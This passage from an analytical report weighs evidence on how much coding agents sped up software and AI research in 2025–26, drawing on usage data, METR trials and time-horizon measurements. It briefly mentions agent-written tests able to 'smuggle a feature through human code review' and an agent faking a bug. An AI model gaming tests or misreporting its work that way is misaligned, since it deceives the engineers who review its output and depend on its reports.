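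That incident probably happened before the November models came out, so it doesn't show that they had the same fault. Luu's complaints about testing are newer, from mid-2026. He says that people who care about quality rate the tests models write by default as somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. Em Chu, a compiler engineer he quotes, calls them "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Models can also write fuzzers, programs that run software on many random inputs. These often find serious bugs within minutes but miss basic cases that a hasty human would have covered.

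Luu responds by surrounding the agents with checks. One of his systems turns customers' support tickets into proposed fixes, a person reviews every fix, and so far he knows of no false alarms. Despite their difference in tone, Luu and Karpathy both find agents very useful and don't trust them without checks, although Luu prefers heavy automated testing to human code review.

### Accounts from inside the companies

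Some of the most dramatic claims came from people at the companies that build AI. One OpenAI developer said he no longer wrote code by hand, according to The Decoder. Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, asked Claude Code to solve a problem in coordinating many agents that people at Google had been working on since the previous year. In a post quoted in the round-up *Claude Codes*, she said that "it generated what we built last year in an hour".

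Dogan was praising a competitor's product, which makes her more believable than someone promoting their own. But Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has billions at stake in Anthropic. The comparison between a year and an hour is also less extreme than it sounds. Dogan says Google had various options and not everyone there agreed on them, so part of the year probably went into deciding what to build. By the time she gave Claude Code the problem, she understood it very well. She also says the result was "not perfect" and that she was still working on it.

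*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, and average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are better evidence than a testimonial because they summarize actual sessions. However, Anthropic sells the product and chose which measures to publish, and its engineers know the tool unusually well. The period also included more than one new model and many changes to the harness, so the figures cannot show what Opus 4.5 contributed.

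Investors have an interest too. At the event where Karpathy spoke, Sonya Huang of Sequoia declared 2026 the year of agents. Ronacher warns that many people who publish opinions about these tools have invested in them or are paid to promote them, and he admits his own preference for Claude is based on "vibes".

### How much did use grow?

Apart from the GitHub figure, the numbers below all concern Anthropic. They measure quite different things.

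| Measure | What it counts | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue run rate | Anthropic's recent revenue, projected over a year | About $9 billion, end of 2025 | About $81 billion, 31 October 2026 |
| Claude Code user base | People using Claude Code | – | Doubled between January and mid-February 2026 |
| Time spent | Average hours per Claude Code user | – | 20 hours a week, June 2026 |
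| GitHub activity | Share of projects on GitHub with coding-agent activity | – | More than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026 |
| Median turn | How long Claude Code typically works before it stops | 40 to 55 seconds, late 2025 | About 45 seconds, February 2026 |
| Longest turns | The duration that only 1 turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | About 42 minutes, February 2026 |
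| Full auto-approval | Sessions in which the user lets every action run without asking | – | About 20% for newer users and over 40% for users with 750 sessions, February 2026 |

Revenue shows the most striking growth. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* gives Anthropic's run rate as about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026. It passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Anthropic itself reported a run rate of $81 billion as of October 31 in a filing with the US securities regulator, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

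Anthropic's actual revenue supports its run rate, a measure that can mislead because it assumes a good month will repeat for a year. The company told investors that its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 passed $11.5 billion, more than 14 times as much as a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*). Four such quarters would bring in $46 billion, almost exactly the run rate in May. Percentage growth has since slowed to about 25% in the three months to the end of October, and Anthropic warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

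These figures cover the whole company, and Claude Code accounts for only part of them. 吕 (2026), in *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, calls Claude Code the core driver of the growth and estimates that 75% to 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay to use its models through its API. Customers can use the API for many things besides coding agents.

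The figures on GitHub and on hours come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The GitHub measure counts projects in which agents were active, so a project where an agent made one small fix could count as much as one that an agent built from scratch.

### How long did people let Claude Code work?

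Anthropic's February study comes closer to measuring delegation. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds during the months when Karpathy and the others were changing their habits, and turn length was also stable at nearly every percentile below the 99th.

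The longest turns became much longer. In late September, fewer than 1 turn in 1,000 lasted at least 25 minutes, so Karpathy's half-hour dashboard job would have been extremely unusual. By early January, more than 1 in 1,000 lasted at least 45 minutes. The enthusiasts were describing something real, but such long turns were still rare in ordinary use.

The median turn length could have stayed flat even if each ordinary user delegated a little more every month, because the number of users was growing fast and beginners give agents less freedom. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of delegation, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a better model may finish the same job in less time.

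Claude Code asks permission before each action unless the user changes the setting. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, and among those with 750 sessions, more than 40% did. Because this compares newer users with more experienced ones, it doesn't show that auto-approval became more common between autumn and spring.

Anthropic interprets the difference as trust that builds with experience, but part of it could be a survivor effect, because people who found the agent untrustworthy would mostly have quit long before reaching 750 sessions. The sample includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached that number by mid-February had averaged at least five sessions a day. Separating the two explanations would require tracking the same users over time.

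Experienced users still supervised Claude Code, but instead of approving each step in advance, they let it run and stepped in when something went wrong. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

### Why did opinion change so suddenly?

Better models are the obvious explanation for the change in how people used agents, and the benchmarks support it, since Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 in every harness. A small improvement can change people's habits completely, so better models could explain the change even though the benchmark gains look too small.

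Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code by hand (again, the numbers are invented). Reviewing an agent's version takes 5 minutes, and if it is bad, fixing it takes another hour. If the agent succeeds 55% of the time, delegating takes 5 + 0.45 × 60 = 32 minutes on average, slightly longer than working by hand. At 65%, delegating takes 26 minutes, so an improvement of 10 percentage points would lead a sensible programmer to go from delegating none of these jobs to delegating all of them.

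Real programmers do many kinds of tasks, so the switch would be less abrupt. But this is roughly what Willison means by an invisible capability line, and it explains how Karpathy could go from 20% to 80% without agents becoming four times better. It could also explain why Ronacher switched in June and Macha in early 2026. They would have reached the threshold at different times if their work differed, or if one needed longer than the other to repair an agent's mistakes.

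The longest turns grew steadily, without a jump when a new model came out. Anthropic says this suggests that new models were not the only cause, and that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements also mattered. But growth could look steady even if new models were driving it, because users adopt a new model at different times and need a while to discover what it can do. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which blurs any jump further.

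The Christmas break also played a part, as Karpathy, Willison and Fowler all say. Busy people had time to try models that had been out for a few weeks, so the excitement peaked after the releases. The break also gave them time for personal projects, which suit agents better than most office work because they have no customers and often no old code to fit in with. Karpathy filled a folder with side projects, and Ford revived ones he had abandoned a decade earlier. Willison admits he got over-excited. He had an agent write a version of JavaScript in Python, which he later called "buggy, slow, insecure" and of no use to anyone, and he has quietly retired quite a few other projects from those weeks.

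The break was probably not the main cause, because most of the growth lasted beyond it. The longest turns got a little shorter after mid-January, but they kept most of the 20 minutes they had gained since September. Anthropic suggests that they shortened because people were returning from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Claude Code's user base doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic's run rate grew fivefold by May. Willison (2026) noticed that the GitHub contributions of Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, were sparse from June to November, picked up sharply in December and also stayed high in January and February.

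Higher usage limits over the holidays could also have inflated activity until the limits returned to normal a week or two later, but that could not explain months of growth in revenue from businesses that pay for what they use.

Imitation is harder to rule out. Karpathy had told a large audience that anyone who missed a tenfold boost had only their own skills to blame, which gave people a reason to try agents and perhaps to exaggerate their success. He himself predicted "AI hype productivity theater". Imitation probably brought in many of the new users, but it is a weaker explanation for converts like Macha, who had heard the same enthusiasm for two years and found the earlier tools disappointing each time.

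Better harnesses seem to have mattered less to the timing, because most of the important features existed by September. In December, Ronacher still considered the basic design of Claude Code, which he had adopted that spring, state of the art. The evidence suggests that better models made delegation worthwhile for many more people, the break gave them time to notice, and their posts persuaded others.

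### What growth in use can show

People who keep paying for a tool and use it 20 hours a week presumably believe it helps them. Only measurements of their output can show whether they are right.

Revenue is a particularly poor guide to success because Anthropic's business customers mostly pay by the token. An agent that needs three attempts at a job costs about three times as much as one that succeeds the first time, and customers still pay for an agent that works for an hour and fails. As Yicai reported, Claude Code has turned single conversations into continuous work that consumes huge numbers of tokens. Revenue could therefore grow much faster than the number of jobs agents complete. Use doesn't measure dependability either. Luu, for example, responded to a faked bug by using agents more.

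Usage data are more informative about what people delegate. In Anthropic's larger study, people made about 70% of the planning decisions in an average session, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions in each. So most users were having Claude carry out work they had largely planned themselves, which is the partial delegation Karpathy had predicted.

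Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% of the total in October to 19% in April, while the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. Agents may have been leaving fewer mistakes behind, but the share of repairs would also fall if new users brought other kinds of work, even if agents made as many mistakes as before.

Anthropic also tried to measure success by having a model read each transcript and judge whether the user had achieved their goal. A session counted as a verified success only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit (a saved change to the code). About 30% of sessions by people in software jobs met this standard. The other 70% were not all failures, since many useful sessions leave no such evidence. But Anthropic cannot see what happens after a session, so a program that passed its tests in December counts as a verified success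 even if it was abandoned by spring, as many of Willison's holiday projects were.

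## Did developers get more done?

In the first half of 2025 METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a trial in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but were slower. The tools they used are long out of date, so the result can't be used to judge the agents of 2026. But it shows that programmers can misjudge their own speed, which is a good reason to check the enthusiastic reports from the winter of 2025–26 against measurements.

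### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks their projects needed and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they had defined the tasks before the flip, they could not save the easy ones for AI. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

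Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers' estimates correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long jobs from short ones and were wrong mainly about the effect of AI. Screen recordings suggest that the time went to prompting, waiting, reading output and doing nothing, which took up a larger share of the work with AI, while writing code and looking things up took up a smaller share. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may well have made the time feel shorter.

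The setting was difficult for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, had strict standards and relied on knowledge their developers had never written down. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues had timed 96 Google engineers on one assigned task and found them about 21% faster with AI, with a wide margin of error (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Both results could be right, since METR's developers knew their own code better than an engineer knows the code for an assigned task.

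The blogger Dubach considers the gap between perceived and measured speed more robust than the slowdown. That seems right, because the slowdown depended on particular tools and projects, while better tools don't make people better at guessing how long a job would have taken without them. The developers took 1.19 times as long with the tools as without them but believed they took 0.8 times as long, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size can hide a small slowdown, but it cannot explain Karpathy's report of finishing a weekend's work in 30 minutes.

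### Why the second trial broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were already using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) published results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. A minus sign in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
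| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers went from slower to faster with AI, but both later intervals include zero, so on the raw figures alone, AI might have made no difference. The trial also started three months before the November models came out, and METR gives no separate estimate for work done with those models.

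METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement, because developers had begun to refuse to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that would bar them from using it on half their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study so that they could be sure of using AI on them. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

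Holding back tasks biases the result against AI. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four but doesn't change it for the other six, AI saves 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of those four out of the study, the remaining seven tasks show a saving of only 7%. Losing the most enthusiastic AI users has a similar effect on the average across developers. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true gain for these developers.

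Nobody knows how far the true speed-up is above that bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, starts from an average speed-up of about 6% across the sample and finds speed-ups of between 5% and 25% for different tasks and developers. It also models the selection, using assumptions that deliberately favour high speed-ups, and still estimates only about 20%. But no such adjustment can show how much the people who never signed up would have gained.

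The trial had other problems. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, struggled to say how long any one task had taken. If they counted the time spent waiting for an agent, they made AI look slower than it was. Some also chose different work because they had agents. An agent may save many hours on a tool that nobody would have built by hand, but those hours are worth less than hours saved on necessary work.

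By early 2026, experienced developers were turning down paid work on tasks they had chosen themselves because they might have to do it without AI. They evidently strongly preferred working with agents, but given the results of METR's first trial, that preference is not enough to show that they were faster.

### Surveys give much higher figures

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that heavy users among its staff had estimated their productivity gains, with a median of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these numbers were inflated, in a post that wunan copied to the forum LessWrong. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic staff survey and found that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

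METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers, who reported a median speed-up of 3 times but a smaller increase in the value of their work, of 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, they thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so their results don't strictly conflict. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest answers of any group.

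If the respondents overestimated their speed-up as much as the developers in the first trial did, the threefold speed-up they reported would be about twofold. This correction is rough, because people may judge agents more or less accurately than they judged Cursor. But it suggests that the gain could be large even if the survey figures are badly inflated.

### What the code itself shows

Epoch AI, a research group, looked at finished work instead of asking people. It examined 7,524 changes that roughly 500 accounts contributed to OpenAI's public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of the days when people contributed, one person's output for the day would have taken more than 24 hours without AI.

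No one can do that by hand in a day, but a change added to the project one day may have taken the whole week before. The estimates also come from models, and the people who build Codex are probably among the most favourable groups to study.

Anthropic's figure is larger. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the main version of a project as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity.

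Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the figure implies for researchers' total output. Every economic model in Kwa's note gives a gain of more than 2 times from coding agents alone, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, since Karpathy's agents wrote 1,000 lines where 100 were enough, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even good extra code can achieve little. A commenter on Kwa's note can now test more product ideas in code, but finds good ones about as often as before.

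### Why faster coding need not mean faster delivery

Besides coding, a software project requires people to decide what to build, agree on it, review the changes and release them. If a project takes ten weeks, four of them spent coding, and agents make coding three times faster, the coding takes about 1.33 weeks. The other work still takes six weeks, so the whole project takes about 7.33 weeks and is about 1.36 times faster.

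In general, if coding is a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. This is Amdahl's law. If coding is 40% of the work, even instant coding would make the project only 1.67 times faster. Each further improvement also saves less time. Tripling coding speed again would shorten the project from 7.33 weeks to 6.44.

So a programmer can be right that coding has become three times faster while a manager sees projects finish only about a quarter sooner. To shorten projects much more, agents have to take over some of the other six weeks, and the AI companies have begun to publish figures on that.

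### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

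Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Writing that code is ordinary, demanding software engineering, which coding agents are supposed to do best.

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers may have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. Or they may have started delegating harder tasks, which would hide some of any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation could affect the comparison.

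Longer tasks also still often needed human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, in data through July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI nevertheless announced in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Karpathy had a broader job in mind, since his intern would also learn from experience and use ordinary office software.

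By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This figure measures activity, much of which could be wasted. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months, but the choice was hypothetical. OpenAI's interviewees still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement.

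A smaller finding in OpenAI's September report is more persuasive. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. The researchers had no reason to ask for help less often unless they were getting it elsewhere.

### Did Anthropic's research speed up?

METR investigated whether this activity was speeding up model improvement. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models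 About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

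METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, so the assessment does not show that the November agents immediately affected research.

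Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). There was also no control group. However, Anthropic had been playing down the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. The result also exceeded the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

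Even at METR's low figure of 1.3, with 80% of the increase due to AI, AI would have raised the pace of a whole research organization by about a quarter. This is the best evidence against the simplest reading of the decade forecast, that agents will be of little use until about 2035. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary software companies, whose staff don't build the models and can't use the unreleased ones.

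Doubling the overall pace would require a much larger gain in researchers' own work. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates the size of that gain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through extra training compute and better methods, so if compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so this speedup takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because good ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report 12.

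The agreement between those two numbers is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the assumption that labour counts for half. If labour counted for two-thirds, the same acceleration would need only about 3 to 5 times as much labour. The 12 is also self-reported, so it has all the problems that METR's trials exposed.

### Review as the next limit

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. In software, that bottleneck is likely to be code review. If a team can review 25 changes a day and agents triple its output from 20 changes to 60, it can still merge only 25 reviewed changes a day. It delivers a quarter more, and 35 changes join the review queue every day.

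Review can also use up the time agents save. In the ten-week project, faster coding saved 2.67 weeks, but the project would finish no sooner if people needed that much longer to understand and correct the agents' code. How often the code is good enough to merge therefore matters as much as how fast agents write it.

OpenAI had this problem in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 it released a large batch of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. The release also included formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can check line by line. Most software has only tests, which don't catch every error.

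Anthropic's engineers have already handed over some of the checking to Claude. In one of the company's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This saves the engineer a lot of time if they can trust the tests, but much less if they have to review the whole repair first.

A team with a growing queue can move people from writing code to reviewing it, or use other agents as reviewers. It can also merge changes that nobody has read closely. That would immediately raise the amount of code merged per engineer, but any mistakes would cause problems only later.

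## How much longer were the tasks that agents could finish?

An agent saves the most review time on jobs it can finish properly without help. METR, the group that ran the productivity trials, also measures how long those jobs can be. Its results show the change of late 2025 more clearly than the launch benchmarks do, but the exact figures are much less certain than METR's well-known chart suggests.

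### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs. To get these times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The professionals average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and get the same instructions as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. If it has no usable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

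Each agent then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and METR records only whether it passed or failed. It fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time. The fit finds two numbers for each model: *h*, the length at which it succeeds half the time, and β, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

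*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At *p* = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the 50% horizon is *h*. At *p* = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, and a smaller β puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but they can also run far longer than their horizon. Anthropic advertised runs of more than 30 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR put that model's 50% horizon at about 2 hours.

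A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success varies widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that, across METR's data, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. Rerunning a failed agent therefore often doesn't help.

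### The first estimate for Opus 4.5

On 19 December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had published. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.4 times as long as that of Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released eight weeks before Opus 4.5. This gain was much larger than the one in the launch scores, and closer to what programmers were reporting.

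The estimate was very imprecise, however. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes and overlapped with the intervals for both of the other models. METR did not think the upper end was realistic, but it had too few long tasks to rule it out.

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 289 minutes, or nearly five hours, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Putting both into the formula gives 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.58, and the odds of success fall by about a third each time a task doubles in length. Taken literally, the same curve implies 90% reliability on tasks that take a person about 7 minutes, and 99% reliability only on tasks that take about 7 seconds.

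That last number is not trustworthy, because the top of the curve depends heavily on a few odd results. METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. Such failures should almost never happen under a logistic curve, so including them lowers the fitted slope, β. This makes the curve too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one.

METR showed the effect with Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and left the other results alone. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. By the formula, the 99% horizon would rise more than tenfold, from about 20 seconds to about 4 minutes.

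The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. METR tried eleven alternatives on Opus 4.6, and the reasonable ones gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. One of them caps success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, so it has no 99.9% horizon.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. But the march of nines is about how often agents fail on real work, which can't be read from this curve.

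### How the estimates changed

METR revised its figures repeatedly over the following months.

| Estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Opus 4.6, first estimate | about 14.5 h | – |
| Opus 4.6, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 h to 66 h |
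| Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | – |
| Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | – |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks only and adjusted | 5 h 20 min | – |

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. The estimated time horizon of Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, to 320 minutes. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR also changed the software that runs the tests. On the original tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was slightly lower with the new software and the estimate for Sonnet 4.5 was higher, so the ratio between them shrank from 2.4 to about 1.6.

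Opus 4.6 followed in February, with a 50% horizon first estimated at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on large values of β that had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to just under 12 hours.

Most of METR's tasks are private, but about 15% are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10% for most models, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from four tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 succeeded on those four tasks between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's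 simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them.

METR considers the high scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. If METR is right, the private-only figure unfairly leaves out some of the model's best work. Either way, a handful of tasks accounts for almost 5 hours of a 12-hour horizon.

### How fast did horizons grow?

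The growth rate matters more than any single estimate for judging a ten-year forecast. In METR's original data, the length of tasks that agents could finish doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time is much shorter over more recent periods, especially when measured with the enlarged set of tasks.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
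|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the full period match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time for the period from 2023 on by about a fifth. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which lowered the scores of the old models and raised those of the new ones. It considers the new set better overall, but it had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so a different reasonable choice could have given a different trend.

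*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new data, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could quickly increase their spending on reinforcement learning while it used little of their computing power, but they can't keep doing so once it uses a sizeable share.

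### Objections to the measure

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best available for predicting very capable AI, and people constantly repost the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The objections are mostly about whether the chart can support such claims.

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Each one is self-contained and has a clear goal that a program can check, whereas most work involves other people, unclear goals and background knowledge. METR acknowledges this and says an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every job. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents' results were substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests scored it.

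METR also times people who have little background in each task. It compares them to new hires or freelancers and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Someone who already works on the project may finish a five-hour task much faster. This matters less for Karpathy's forecast than for claims about experienced staff, because an intern also starts without the background, though interns pick it up within weeks.

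A separate problem is the small number of long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but people had completed only 5 of them, and METR used estimated times for the other 26. No task was longer than 30 hours. METR responds that its confidence intervals already account for the chance involved in which tasks were included, which it considers the largest source of uncertainty. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

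The human times are rough as well. METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4. Errors of this size particularly distort the recorded lengths of the longest tasks. If several tasks take 8 hours and the estimates for them vary widely, the ones recorded as 20-hour tasks will mostly be overestimates. An agent that completes them gets credit for longer tasks than it finished.

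METR tried to measure how much errors in the data affected the horizons by adding more errors, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to data with none. The method suggests that removing the errors would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by about 36%, but METR warns that anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%. Some horizons were still above 8 hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths cannot explain the long horizons.

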